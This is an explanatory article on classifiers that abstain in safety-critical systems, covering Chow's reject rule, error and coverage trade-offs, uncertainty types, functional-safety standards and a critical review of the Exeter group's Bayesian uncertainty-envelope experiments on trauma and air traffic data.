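# Probabilistic classifiers in safety-critical systems: abstention, safety evidence and regulation

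## What an abstaining classifier does and what a safety case asks of it

A probabilistic classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one of several classes and gives a probability for each class. Given a chest scan, it might return "tumour" with probability 0.92 and "no tumour" with probability 0.08. Engineers use such classifiers in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples are diagnostic aids in hospitals, obstacle detection in vehicles and collision warnings in air traffic control.

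An abstaining classifier withholds the class and flags the case when its probabilities fall below a set threshold. A fallback then takes over, which may be a person, a simpler system or a safe stop. Abstention is also called the "reject option", "omission" or "referral". From 2003, a group at Exeter argued that trustworthy confidence figures, combined with abstention, could form part of the safety argument for a learned program. Learned programs need such an argument because the usual way of showing that software is correct does not work for them.

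### Learning from examples

For conventional software, engineers specify what the program must do with each permitted input, then check the code against that specification by review, testing or proof. To build a classifier learned from data, they instead collect examples labelled with their correct classes, choose a family of candidate models, and run an algorithm that picks the model whose outputs best fit the examples. They usually do this because nobody can write down a rule for the task, such as separating a tumour from healthy tissue. The examples give the correct class only for the cases collected, so there is no complete specification to verify the classifier against.

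Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) write in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a model that generalises beyond its data is "never provably correct but only hypothetical". For engineering, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) conclude in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that some errors will always remain, however careful the team is. They add that some published "safety verification" of neural networks shows only that small disturbances of an input do not change the output. This is useful, but a classifier can pass such a test by giving the same wrong answer every time. They propose estimating the probability of the remaining errors, as engineers already do for random hardware faults.

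### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a classifier must answer all 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Its designers then add a threshold, and it abstains on 1,000 cases, 400 of which it would have got wrong.

| | Correct class | Wrong class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 8,900 | 100 | 9,000 |
| Withheld | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Coverage is the share of all cases that the classifier answers, here 90%. The residual error rate is the share of all cases that it answers wrongly, 100 in 10,000, or 1.0%. The accepted error rate is the share of answered cases that are wrong, 100 in 9,000, or 1.1%. It equals the residual error rate divided by coverage. Abstention reduces the errors from 500 to 100 but also withholds 600 correct answers.

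The residual and accepted error rates hardly differ at 90% coverage, but they differ widely at low coverage. If a classifier answers only 1,000 of 10,000 cases and gets 100 of those wrong, its residual error rate is 1.0%, but its accepted error rate is 10%. The residual rate is the one to use when counting harm across the whole stream of cases, while an operator who has to act on a particular answer needs the accepted rate.

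The classifier's abstention in the example is better than random but imperfect. Withholding 1,000 cases at random would have caught about 50 errors and left the error rate among accepted answers at 5%. A perfect selection would have withheld only the 500 wrong answers. In the example, 40% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. Withholding mostly correct answers is not in itself a defect, because a 40% chance of error is reason enough to abstain in many settings.

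*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, lists a quality measure that counts a case as a success if the classifier answers it correctly or withholds a wrong answer. By that measure, the abstaining classifier scores 93% (8,900 correct answers plus 400 withheld wrong ones), while the original, which never abstained, scores 95%. The measure treats withholding a correct answer as equal to giving a wrong one, which is hard to defend wherever wrong answers injure people. The accuracy-reject curve, which the survey also describes, is more informative. It plots the accuracy of the answered cases against the share withheld as the threshold moves. The table above gives one point on such a curve.

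A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 90% of the cases to which it gives a 90% probability of tumour turn out to be tumours. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, and it does not by itself make a classifier useful. If 2% of patients have a tumour, a program that returns "2%" for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can sort its cases because they all receive the same probability. Useful abstention also requires that the probabilities differ between easy and hard cases.

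### Chow's rule

In two papers, C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, worked out which cases a classifier should withhold. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits the first, from 1957, with finding the best classifier when the share of abstentions is capped. The second, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is the standard reference for the version of the problem in which each abstention carries a fixed penalty.

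The derivation is short. Let p(y | x) be the probability that input x belongs to class y, and let L(y, a) be the cost of answering a when the truth is y. The expected cost of answering a is the sum of p(y | x) · L(y, a) over all classes y. Call the lowest such cost r(x):

r(x) = min over a of Σ p(y | x) · L(y, a)

Abstaining incurs a fixed loss c. Since the decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on any other, the classifier minimizes its total loss by choosing the option with the lower loss for each input. It should give its best answer if r(x) is below c and abstain if r(x) is above c. If the two are equal, it can do either.

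When every error has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, r(x) is one minus the highest class probability, and the rule is to abstain if the highest probability is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this case to show that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities, since true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both exceed 0.8 and lead to the same decision. With two classes, the highest probability is never below one half, so abstaining is never worthwhile if its loss is more than half that of an error.

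In the 10,000 cases, 1,000 abstentions prevent 400 errors. By this rough check, making all 1,000 abstentions is worthwhile if an abstention is less than 0.4 times as bad as an error. Chow's rule applies the same test to each case separately.

Many organisations cannot put a number on the harm of an abstention, but they may be able to state an acceptable error rate or how many cases their staff can take over. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same kind of strategy is optimal whether the organisation sets a penalty per abstention, a maximum average loss among answered cases or a minimum coverage. The strategy is to rank the inputs by r(x) and answer those below a threshold, choosing at random among ties if necessary. When the average loss is capped, the best threshold is at or above the cap, because very safe cases lower the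 average enough to allow riskier ones. An optimal system that meets a 1% average error target may therefore answer individual cases that have a 10% or 20% chance of error.

Chow's 1970 paper also contains a striking relation between errors and abstentions. Raise the tolerated error probability t slightly, and the cases that the classifier newly answers all have an error probability of about t. If R(t) is the share of cases withheld, the residual error rate E(t) follows by adding up these slices:

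E(t) = −∫ s dR(s), from s = 0 to s = t

If the class probabilities are exact, one can calculate the error rate from the abstention rate without checking any answers. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls this condition impossible to meet in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the probabilities are estimated, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions, and separate thresholds for the classes can do better.

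How much miscalibration matters depends on how the team sets the threshold. If the team computes the threshold from the costs of errors and abstentions, the probabilities must be accurate at that threshold. If it instead adjusts the threshold until the error rate on accepted test cases is low enough, Franc and colleagues show that the scores only need to rank cases correctly by their risk of error, but the team then needs enough test cases to estimate the error rate reliably.

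### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

So far every error has carried the same loss, which is rarely realistic in safety work. Suppose a hazard detector can clear a case, raise an alert or refer the case to a person. Let the loss be 100 for a missed hazard, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a referral, and let p be the probability that the hazard is present.

If p is the probability of a hazard, clearing the case has an expected loss of 100p. Raising an alert has an expected loss of 1 − p, since it is a mistake only if there is no hazard. Referral has a loss of 0.5 whether or not there is a hazard. Clearing is better than referral when 100p is less than 0.5, so when p is below 0.5%. Alerting is better when 1 − p is less than 0.5, so when p is above 50%. The system refers everything in between.

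The band is rightly asymmetric. The classifier must be 99.5% sure that there is no hazard before it clears a case, but it needs only a 50% chance of a hazard to raise an alert. A single confidence threshold for both answers would be wrong for at least one of them.

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the general formulas and the condition under which referral is worthwhile. Without a referral option, the system would switch from clearing to alerting where 100p equals 1 − p, at a probability of 1 in 101. The expected loss from its better choice peaks there at about 0.99, so the loss from referral must be lower than that. With a referral loss of 0.9, the system refers cases in a narrower band, between 0.9% and 10%. With a referral loss of 0.5, most of the band consists of cases that would otherwise have set off an alert,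 so the human reviewer mainly sees would-be false alarms, with a few real hazards among them.

The lower threshold relies heavily on calibration. A classifier that returns 0.3% where the truth is 3% will clear a case that it should have referred, at six times the expected cost of a referral. The figures 100, 1 and 0.5 also need a source. Hu remarks that an application may supply the costs of errors but generally leaves the cost of a referral unknown. Both thresholds in the example depend on the referral cost.

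### Overlapping classes and missing data

A middling probability can have two causes. Sometimes the classes overlap, so some patients with exactly the same readings have the disease and others do not. Data from more patients with those readings will not help, although a further test might. In other cases, the classifier has seen too few similar examples to tell which class this one belongs to. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Most English speakers would give even odds on both, but they could settle the second by looking the word up in a dictionary.

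A single probability does not show whether uncertainty comes from overlap between classes or from ignorance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin and considers every possible bias equally likely. This does no harm if the decision has to be made now and the loss from referral is always the same, because Chow's rule uses only that probability. But the source of the uncertainty matters for what to do afterwards, since overlap calls for a better sensor and ignorance calls for more data. It also matters for how far to trust the probability.

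Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the classifier abstains on cases near the border between classes, and in novelty rejection, it abstains on cases unlike anything in the training data. Many common classifiers, including standard neural networks, learn only how likely each class is given the input, not how unusual the input is, so they support only ambiguity rejection. Detecting novel inputs requires a model of the inputs, often a separate program that screens each case before it reaches the classifier.

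Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data need not reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks usually describe it as the part that more data will remove. In Young's example, all the training cases come from one condition, in which the classes are coin flips, but the uncertainty is about a second condition, in which the class depends on a hidden fact. Adding cases from the first condition never reduces this uncertainty, which a single case from the second would remove entirely. Similarly, a vehicle maker may learn nothing from a million more daytime images about an obstacle that looks different only at night. If the missing condition makes up one in 100,000 of the recorded cases, the maker needs something like 100,000 cases before the data begin to help.

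Researchers dispute whether the two-way split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is sound. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers have used the two terms for too many different quantities, and that one should start from the decision and measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This expected loss is the r(x) of Chow's rule, so abstention doesn't need the split. The paper also stresses that the expected loss is calculated from the model's own probabilities and isn't guaranteed to match reality. In November 2026, *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* was still cataloguing contradictions, including an experiment in which measures of aleatoric uncertainty identified unfamiliar inputs better than the epistemic measures meant to do so. The distinction seems useful for thinking about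 causes and remedies, but the case for using it as a pair of numbers in a safety argument is weaker.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a vehicle approaching a pedestrian without braking. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, a definition that *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* quotes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. A safety function is something the system must do to keep a risk acceptable, such as braking in time.

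The safety integrity level (SIL) of a safety function specifies how reliably the function must work. IEC 61508 defines four levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. The risk assessment determines which level applies.

The reliability of a function that acts only occasionally is measured by its probability of failure on demand. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) describes this as the chance that the device is "in a failed state when a demand is placed" on it. In the table that Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces, SIL 2 ranges from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. SIL 1 ranges from one in 100 to one in 10. The required probability is the tolerable rate of hazardous events divided by the rate of demands. If a demand arises every two years and society will tolerate one hazardous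 event in 1,000 years, the function may fail on one demand in 500, which falls within SIL 2.

The 1.0% residual error rate in the worked example differs from the probability of failure on demand, which can be much higher. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 cases contain a real hazard, that 20 of the 100 wrong answers label a hazardous case as safe, and that the fallback catches every hazard among the referrals. The function then fails on 20 of 200 demands, or 10%, which is too high even for SIL 1. When hazards are rare, the overall error rate can be low even if the function misses many of them, because most of the cases in the denominator contain no hazard.

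Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that functions that act continuously are measured by dangerous failures per hour. A camera system that classifies one image per second with a residual error rate of 1.0% produces 36 wrong answers an hour, and its designers must show how few of them can cause a dangerous action.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For conventional software, the evidence is largely about how the developers worked. Kaindl and Kramer note that the software part of IEC 61508 does not require failure probabilities, and that ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, relies on rigorous development to reduce risk. Such rigour does not address the typical fault of a learned classifier, poor generalisation, which can occur even when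 the code is flawless. The safety case therefore also needs error rates, and evidence that the test cases resemble those in use and that the fallback works. Kaindl and Kramer hoped that learning theory would provide upper bounds on the true error rate, but they conceded in 2020 that the bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors.

### The error that raises no flag

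A confidently wrong output is a wrong class that passes the threshold, so the system acts on it. It is the worst output an abstaining classifier can produce, because nothing downstream receives a warning. Using terms from dependable computing, Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, describe a missing output as an omission, which the surrounding system can detect promptly and react to, and a wrong class as a content failure, which has the same form as a correct output. In the worked example, the fallback receives 1,000 flagged cases, while the 100 wrong answers are unmarked among 8,900 correct ones. To find them, an inspector would have to recheck all 9,000 cases, with one error for every 90 checked.

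Such outputs can also be well above the threshold. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image-recognition network misread, one as a "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and the other as a "stone wall" with 88%. Both would have passed the 0.8 threshold derived above. A threshold of 0.9 would have stopped them but also withheld more correct answers. It would not stop errors caused by missing training data if the network gives them a probability close to one. Zoppi and colleagues cite a finding that a common type of neural network almost always gives high confidence far from its training data. To stop such errors using the class probability alone, designers would have to set the threshold so high that the classifier would hardly answer anything.

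## The case for Bayesian confidence estimates

Raising the threshold does little to catch errors to which a network assigns a probability close to one. From 2003 to 2007, six researchers at the University of Exeter worked on a different remedy, which was to fit thousands of models to the same data and treat disagreement among them as a warning. *Bayesian Inductively Learned Modules for Safety Critical Systems* (Fieldsend, Bailey and colleagues, 2003) compares several families of classifier, partly on medical trauma data, and marks off the regions of input where the models disagree. The group later named these regions "uncertainty envelopes".

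### No single true model

Partridge, Bailey and colleagues set out the group's general position in *A Bayesian computer*. They accept that a program learned from examples will get some valid inputs wrong, and that some inputs may have no unequivocally correct class. Yet an air traffic system may need near-perfect results on the inputs that matter. The group therefore relied on "statistics rather than formal logic" and had the program return a probability distribution instead of a class alone.

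Bailey, Everson and colleagues (2004), in *Representing classifier confidence in the safety critical domain*, apply this to safety, where the main danger is a wrong result that people believe. If a classifier returns only a class, its user can judge its reliability only by the test-set error rate, which is the same for easy and hard cases. Class probabilities are more informative, but they usually come from one fitted model, chosen partly arbitrarily. With only a few hundred examples, many models fit the data about equally well but make different predictions for the next case. Bailey and colleagues doubt that a single true model exists when the data are noisy, or that a finite search would find it. They therefore average over all the plausible models in a family, weighting each by how well the data support it.

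Suppose that half of the plausible models give a patient a 95% probability of survival and the other half give 15%. A team that used only one model from the first half would see 95% and act on it, without knowing that other plausible models disagreed. Averaging all the models gives 55%, which is below any sensible threshold for acting.

### Averaging by random sampling

In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution π(θ) states how plausible each setting θ of a model's parameters is before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood L(D | θ) is the probability that a model with those parameters gives to the training data D. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, p(θ | D). The averaged prediction for an input x is then

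p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This integral can be solved exactly only in simple cases. The group approximated it by drawing many models at random, each with a chance proportional to its posterior probability, and averaging their predictions. The average needs no further weighting because better-supported models are drawn more often.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws such a sample. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary model and proposes a small random change to its parameters. If the changed model has a higher posterior probability, the algorithm moves to it. If its posterior probability is, say, a quarter of the current model's, the algorithm moves with a probability of one quarter and otherwise stays put. The algorithm uses only the ratio of the two posteriors, so the rescaling factor cancels out. In the long run, it visits each model in proportion to its posterior probability.

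The early part of the chain still depends on the arbitrary starting point, so the analyst discards it as "burn-in". Successive models also resemble each other, so the analyst keeps only some of them. In one typical run, Bailey and colleagues discarded the first 10,000 steps and kept every seventh model until they had 10,000.

Simple MCMC assumes that all the models have the same number of parameters, but decision trees vary in size. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether two aircraft are less than a certain distance apart, and each question adds parameters. Reversible-jump MCMC, which the statistician Peter Green introduced in 1995, allows moves between models of different sizes. For trees, a "birth" move splits an end node with a new question, and a "death" move undoes such a split. Other moves change a question without changing the size of the tree.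 The acceptance rule for a birth or death includes an extra factor, the probability of proposing the reverse move divided by the probability of proposing the move itself. Without this factor, the chain would visit some sizes too often merely because there are more ways to reach them.

In theory, the sample is faithful only if the chain runs long enough, which is hard to ensure with trees. Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues explain in *Comparison of the Bayesian and Randomised Decision Tree Ensembles* that changing a question near the root reshuffles the cases in every branch below it. Such changes usually make the fit much worse, so the chain rarely accepts them and tends to get stuck on one basic structure. They therefore ran 50 short chains from different random trees and pooled the results. Schetinin, Partridge and colleagues concede in a shorter conference paper, *Experimental Comparison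 of Classification Uncertainty for Randomised and Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles*, that such short chains "seldom reach a stationary distribution". The distribution of the trees being averaged may therefore differ from the true posterior.

### A nearest-neighbour model with probabilities

For most of the early experiments, the group used a simpler family. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training cases most similar to the new one and assigns it to the most common class among them. The probabilistic version, due to the statisticians Chris Holmes and Niall Adams, has a second parameter, β, which sets how strongly the neighbours influence the probability. If aᵢ of the k neighbours belong to class i, then

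p(class i | x) = exp(β aᵢ / k) / Σⱼ exp(β aⱼ / k)

If k is 10 and eight of the ten neighbours survived, the probability of survival is 65% when β is 1 and 97% when β is 6. MCMC samples pairs of k and β values that are plausible given the data.

This formula can give a very confident estimate for an input that resembles nothing in the training data, because every input has nearest neighbours, however distant. Bailey and colleagues corrected this by giving each neighbour a weight that falls with distance, because they wanted a safety-critical classifier to be "equivocal" about cases far from its data. In the example with β = 6, if the neighbours are so far away that each has a weight of 0.1, the probability of survival drops from 97% to 59%. It approaches 50% as the neighbours get more distant.

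### The uncertainty envelope

Bailey and colleagues thought it would be wasteful to apply Chow's rule to the averaged probability at this point. The sample holds thousands of predictions for each case, and the average doesn't show how widely they are spread, which can vary from case to case.

Their method first takes the class with the highest averaged probability, then calculates the share of sampled models that assign the case to a different class. If this share exceeds a preset threshold, the classifier abstains. With a threshold of 0.01 and 5,000 sampled models, it abstains when more than 50 of them give a different class. With a threshold of zero, one is enough. The envelope is the region of input in which the classifier abstains. The group labelled the outcomes "sure correct", "sure incorrect" and "unsure", so the sure-incorrect rate is the residual error rate.

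In *Confidence in classification*, Krzanowski, Fieldsend and colleagues make the fullest case for measuring confidence by counting how many sampled models agree. They argue that a probability threshold is hard to choose and that the right value varies from one data set to the next. A classifier may be reliably right where it gives a probability of 0.6 and occasionally wrong where it gives 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would then withhold the more reliable predictions and accept the less reliable ones. Requiring 95% or 99% of models to agree resembles the confidence levels that statisticians already use. This method works in the same way for any number of classes, and it can be used with classifiers that produce scores instead of probabilities. It needs little extra computing because the sampler has already produced the models.

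Suppose half the models give one patient a 95% probability of survival and the other half give 15%, while every model gives a second patient 55%. Both averages are 55%, so if the averages are right, predicting survival has a 45% chance of being wrong for either patient. Chow's rule therefore treats the two alike. The envelope withholds a prediction for the first patient, because the models fall on both sides of one half, but treats the second prediction as sure, because every model puts survival above one half.

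### Two sets of trauma patients

Bailey and colleagues tested the envelope on predicting whether injured patients would live or die. One data set came from a national audit of emergency patients. They used only the 2,182 severely injured, more than a quarter of whom died, and described each patient by age, type of injury and two standard severity scores. The other set came from London's helicopter emergency service and had 16 measurements for each of 316 patients, half of whom died. They used half of each set for training and half for testing.

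The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.01. The case counts follow from the published percentages.

| | Severe injuries | Helicopter patients |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 1,091 | 158 |
| Error rate without abstention | 12.83% (140) | 18.98% (30) |
| Sure correct | 81.85% (893) | 73.43% (116) |
| Sure incorrect | 8.89% (97) | 16.46% (26) |
| Unsure | 9.26% (101) | 10.11% (16) |
| Wrong answers among the unsure | 43 | 4 |
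| Accepted error rate | 9.8% | 18.3% |

On the severe injuries, the envelope withheld 101 answers, 43 of which were wrong. Withholding 101 at random would have caught about 13 errors. The error rate fell from 12.8% for all answers to 9.8% for those marked "sure". The health service's existing model was wrong in 13.57% of the same cases, so the Bayesian classifier was about as accurate before any abstention and also flagged almost a third of its own errors. Whether a 9.8% error rate is good enough depends on the use.

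Abstention hardly helped on the helicopter patients. Four of the 16 withheld answers were wrong, and withholding 16 at random would have caught about three errors. The error rate among accepted answers fell from 19.0% to 18.3%, far too small a difference to be meaningful with 158 cases. Bailey and colleagues call the picture "not encouraging". They also tried the strictest possible setting, in which the classifier answers only if all the sampled models agree, and it still answered about 16% of all cases wrongly. No threshold on disagreement can catch those errors, because the sampled models all agreed on the wrong answer.

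Averaging lowered the error rate here to 19%, from 22% for the single most probable model. With only 158 cases, that is a difference of about five patients.

### Why agreeing models can be wrong

Agreement among models shows that the data determine whether the class probability is above or below one half, but it does not show how far from one half the probability is. For example, if 60% of patients with identical readings survive, predicting survival for them will be wrong 40% of the time, however much anyone knows about the group.

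Suppose the sampled models estimate this 60% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The 50% mark is one standard deviation below the average, so if the estimates follow a bell curve, about 16% of the models predict death. The envelope flags the patients at any of the usual thresholds. With a hundred times as much data, the standard deviation typically shrinks to one percentage point. The 50% mark is now ten standard deviations away, and every model predicts survival. The envelope therefore passes the patients as sure, even though the prediction is still wrong for 40% of them.

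Bailey and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments. They generated artificial data from two overlapping classes, so that even a perfect classifier would be wrong in 9.3% of cases. As the training set grew, the share of unsure cases shrank towards zero and the sure-incorrect rate approached 9.3%. They thought the decline looked regular enough to estimate how much data a team would need before the classifier had no unsure cases left and performed as well as its family allows. That end point is unattractive for safety, because the system would answer every case and give no warning of any of its errors. A system that applied Chow's rule to accurate probabilities would still withhold answers in cases near the boundary.

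The envelope measures epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Schetinin and colleagues overlook this in their tree comparison. They reason that if 998 of 1,000 classifiers agree on a case, the probability of an error is about 0.002. This would follow if each classifier returned only probabilities of 0 or 1 and the posterior were right. But if every classifier gives the predicted class a probability of 0.6, all 1,000 agree and the probability of an error is 0.4.

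Overlap may not fully explain the results for the helicopter patients. The plausible models agreed on about 90% of the test cases, even though one would expect them to differ widely with only 158 training cases and 16 measurements. All of these models came from one family with two adjustable numbers, k and β, and used the same measure of distance, so they could hardly differ in which injuries they treated as important. Bailey and colleagues identify the reliance on a single family as a problem and propose averaging over several families.

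The narrow family also undermines the precaution for unfamiliar cases. Far from the training data, the distance weights pull the averaged probability towards 50%, as the group intended, and a threshold on that probability would stop the case. But the envelope counts only the class each sampled model predicts. If the nearest neighbours all belong to the same class, every sampled model gives that class something like 51%, so the models all agree. The group's map of the envelope for the artificial data fits this reasoning because the envelope follows the boundary between the classes. Richer models, such as Bayesian neural networks, might disagree more when conditions change, but that needs separate testing.

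### The envelope against Chow's rule

Krzanowski and colleagues compared the envelope with a threshold on the averaged probability. They ran the nearest-neighbour model on five two-class data sets and set the envelope to require 80%, 95% or 99% agreement. For each setting, they looked for the probability threshold that gave the same residual error rate, so the better method is the one that withholds fewer cases. The table shows the results at 99% agreement for four of the data sets. On the fifth, Wisconsin, neither method withheld any cases.

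| Data set | Residual error rate, both methods | Withheld by envelope | Withheld by probability threshold | Matching threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 18.75% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 0.54 |
| Artificial data | 9.8% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 0.57 |
| Sonar | 11.4% | 8.6% | 4.3% | 0.52 |
| Ionosphere | 4.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.51 |

The paper fairly describes the two methods as giving "very comparable results". The simple threshold did slightly better on three data sets, but the gap was three cases out of 70 on Sonar and two out of 151 on Ionosphere. These results give no sign that the shape of the distribution adds anything useful to its average.

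Requiring 99% of models to agree had about the same effect as withholding cases whose averaged probability fell below a threshold of between 0.51 and 0.57. On Pima, a set of diabetes cases, one in five of the answers that passed the 99% test was wrong. Krzanowski and colleagues count the familiarity of a figure like "99%" among the method's advantages, but it could seriously mislead an operator who took it as the chance that the answer is right.

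The designer can also raise the probability threshold until the classifier withholds nearly every case, whereas the envelope can never withhold a case on which all the models agree. On these data sets the envelope ran out of cases to flag quite early. A designer who needs a lower error rate than the envelope can reach has to use another method.

Another part of the same study has held up better. Krzanowski and colleagues argue for comparing classifiers by a form of accuracy-reject curve, because total accuracy can mislead. On Ionosphere, a nearest-neighbour model with an adjustable distance measure classified 98.0% of cases correctly, against 94.7% for the two simpler versions, yet it had the worst curve of the three over most of the range of thresholds. They found this puzzling and warned that small test sets make such curves erratic. But if the result is real, a team that chose its classifier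 by accuracy alone would have picked the wrong one for use with abstention.

### Air traffic conflict alerts

The group's other safety application was short-term conflict alert, which warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come dangerously close. *A Bayesian Methodology for Estimating Uncertainty of Decisions in Safety-Critical Systems*, by Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues, used 2,500 radar cycles from the UK's National Air Traffic Services. The cycles were six seconds apart, and 984 of them were labelled "alert". Twelve features described the distances between the two aircraft, their velocities and the time since the last radar contact. In each of five runs, the researchers sampled decision trees with reversible-jump MCMC, training on half of the cycles and testing on the other half.

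In the first run, the averaged trees misclassified 14.3% of the test cycles and, at 99% agreement, were confident and correct on 62.77%. The authors do not report the share that was confident and wrong, which a safety engineer would want most, but the other two figures give its possible range. If the classifier withheld all of its errors, it abstained on 37.2% of the cycles and every answer it gave was right. If it withheld none of them, it abstained on 22.9% and 18.6% of its answers were wrong. The system might be worth considering for service in the first case but would not be in the second.

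The results also don't separate missed alerts from false alarms, although the two have very different consequences. The test may also have been too easy. Each pair of aircraft contributed about 40 cycles on average, so the set covers only about 60 encounters. Schetinin and colleagues describe splitting the cycles, rather than the pairs, between training and testing. If cycles from one encounter ended up in both sets, the classifier was tested on cases nearly identical to ones it had learned from.

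Nobody can read an average of 10,000 trees, so much of the study is about finding one tree to represent the ensemble. The procedure first keeps the trees that correctly classify the most training cases on which the ensemble is confident and correct. It then removes the training cases that the ensemble gets wrong, keeps the trees with the fewest errors on the rest, and picks the smallest. In four of the five runs, the selected tree made fewer test errors than the single most probable tree. In at least the first run, every individual tree did worse than the full average. A controller or an inspector could follow the selected tree's questions one by one, though the tree shown in the study has several dozen. However, a single tree can't provide the disagreement between trees on which the confidence estimate depends.

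### Bayesian trees against randomised trees

A team can build many models without Bayesian statistics. In a randomised ensemble, the algorithm builds each tree separately and picks at random among the 20 best questions at every node, which is much simpler than sampling from a posterior. Schetinin and colleagues compared an ensemble of 200 randomised trees with the pooled chains, requiring 99% agreement before either ensemble gave an answer. The table shows the average results on seven public data sets, with total error calculated from the reported accuracy.

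| Data set | Randomised: total error | Randomised: withheld | Randomised: confidently wrong | Bayesian: total error | Bayesian: withheld | Bayesian: confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 5.6% | 7.0% | 16.5% | 4.7% | 87.3% | 0.6% |
| Wisconsin | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| Image | 5.8% | 6.5% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Votes | 4.8% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 44.0% | 2.5% |
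| Sonar | 21.7% | 9.6% | 35.6% | 18.6% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Vehicle | 28.1% | 8.8% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 96.9% | 0.2% |
| Pima | 19.8% | 14.6% | 18.7% | 20.3% | 62.1% | 4.4% |

The Bayesian trees gave far fewer confidently wrong answers on every data set, at about the same total accuracy. Schetinin and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian trees suit safety-critical work better, since an error of this kind "may be fatal". In the conference paper, they call the randomised ensembles over-confident. The Bayesian results also varied less between runs, though the researchers acknowledge in the same paper that the way they divided the data for the randomised trees added to the variation.

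But the Bayesian trees also withheld far more answers. On Sonar they answered about one or two of the 70 test cases, and in the conference paper's version of the experiment they answered none. A classifier can avoid confident errors by withholding almost every answer, so a low rate of such errors at 2% coverage is not evidence of reliable confidence estimates. A fair comparison would adjust the two agreement thresholds until both ensembles answered the same share of cases, and then count the errors.

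The accepted error rates show that the advantage is uneven. On Ionosphere, the Bayesian trees answered 12.7% of the cases and were wrong in 4.7% of those answers, the same as their error rate on all cases. Abstention therefore appears not to have reduced the error rate, although the figure is very rough because it is based on about 19 answers and one error. On Votes, the error rates with and without abstention were also about equal. The best evidence for the method comes from Image, where the trees answered nearly 500 of the 2,100 test cases without an error. At their overall error rate, they would have made about 28 errors. On Pima, the accepted error rate was 11.6%, down from 20.3% on all cases, but the trees withheld answers in 62% of the cases.

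Schetinin and colleagues varied the agreement threshold for one data set, Wisconsin. They report that between 90% and 100% agreement, the two ensembles had rather similar average rates of confidently wrong and withheld answers. The Bayesian ensemble's advantage was smaller variation. This is the study's closest approximation to a comparison at equal coverage, and it gives little support to the large differences in the table.

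Three of the randomised results, those for Ionosphere, Image and Sonar, are hard to make sense of because the confidently wrong share is larger than the total error rate. This should be impossible, since every confidently wrong answer is also an error. On Ionosphere, 76.5% of answers were confident and correct and 7.0% were withheld. Even if all the withheld answers had been right, accuracy could not exceed 83.5%, yet the reported accuracy is 94.4%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The very wide intervals around these figures do not resolve it, since averages over the same runs should still respect the limit. The other four data sets show no such conflict, but the most dramatic contrasts in the table come from the three affected ones.

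The conference paper attributes the large disagreement among the Bayesian trees to sparse data. Sonar has 60 features and only 138 training cases, so many different trees fit. The short chains may be another reason. If each chain stayed near its random starting tree, some of the disagreement came from the sampling rather than from real uncertainty about the data.

The choice of model family matters at least as much. Krzanowski and colleagues had used nearest neighbours on Sonar and Ionosphere, with the same training and test set sizes and the same 99% agreement requirement. Their classifier withheld 8.6% of cases on Sonar and 2.0% on Ionosphere, whereas the trees withheld 97.8% and 87.3%. It was somewhat more accurate than the trees on Sonar and about as accurate on Ionosphere. The level of agreement therefore depends heavily on how many different shapes the models can take. A requirement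 such as "99% of models must agree" means different things for different kinds of model, so a safety standard could not simply prescribe it.

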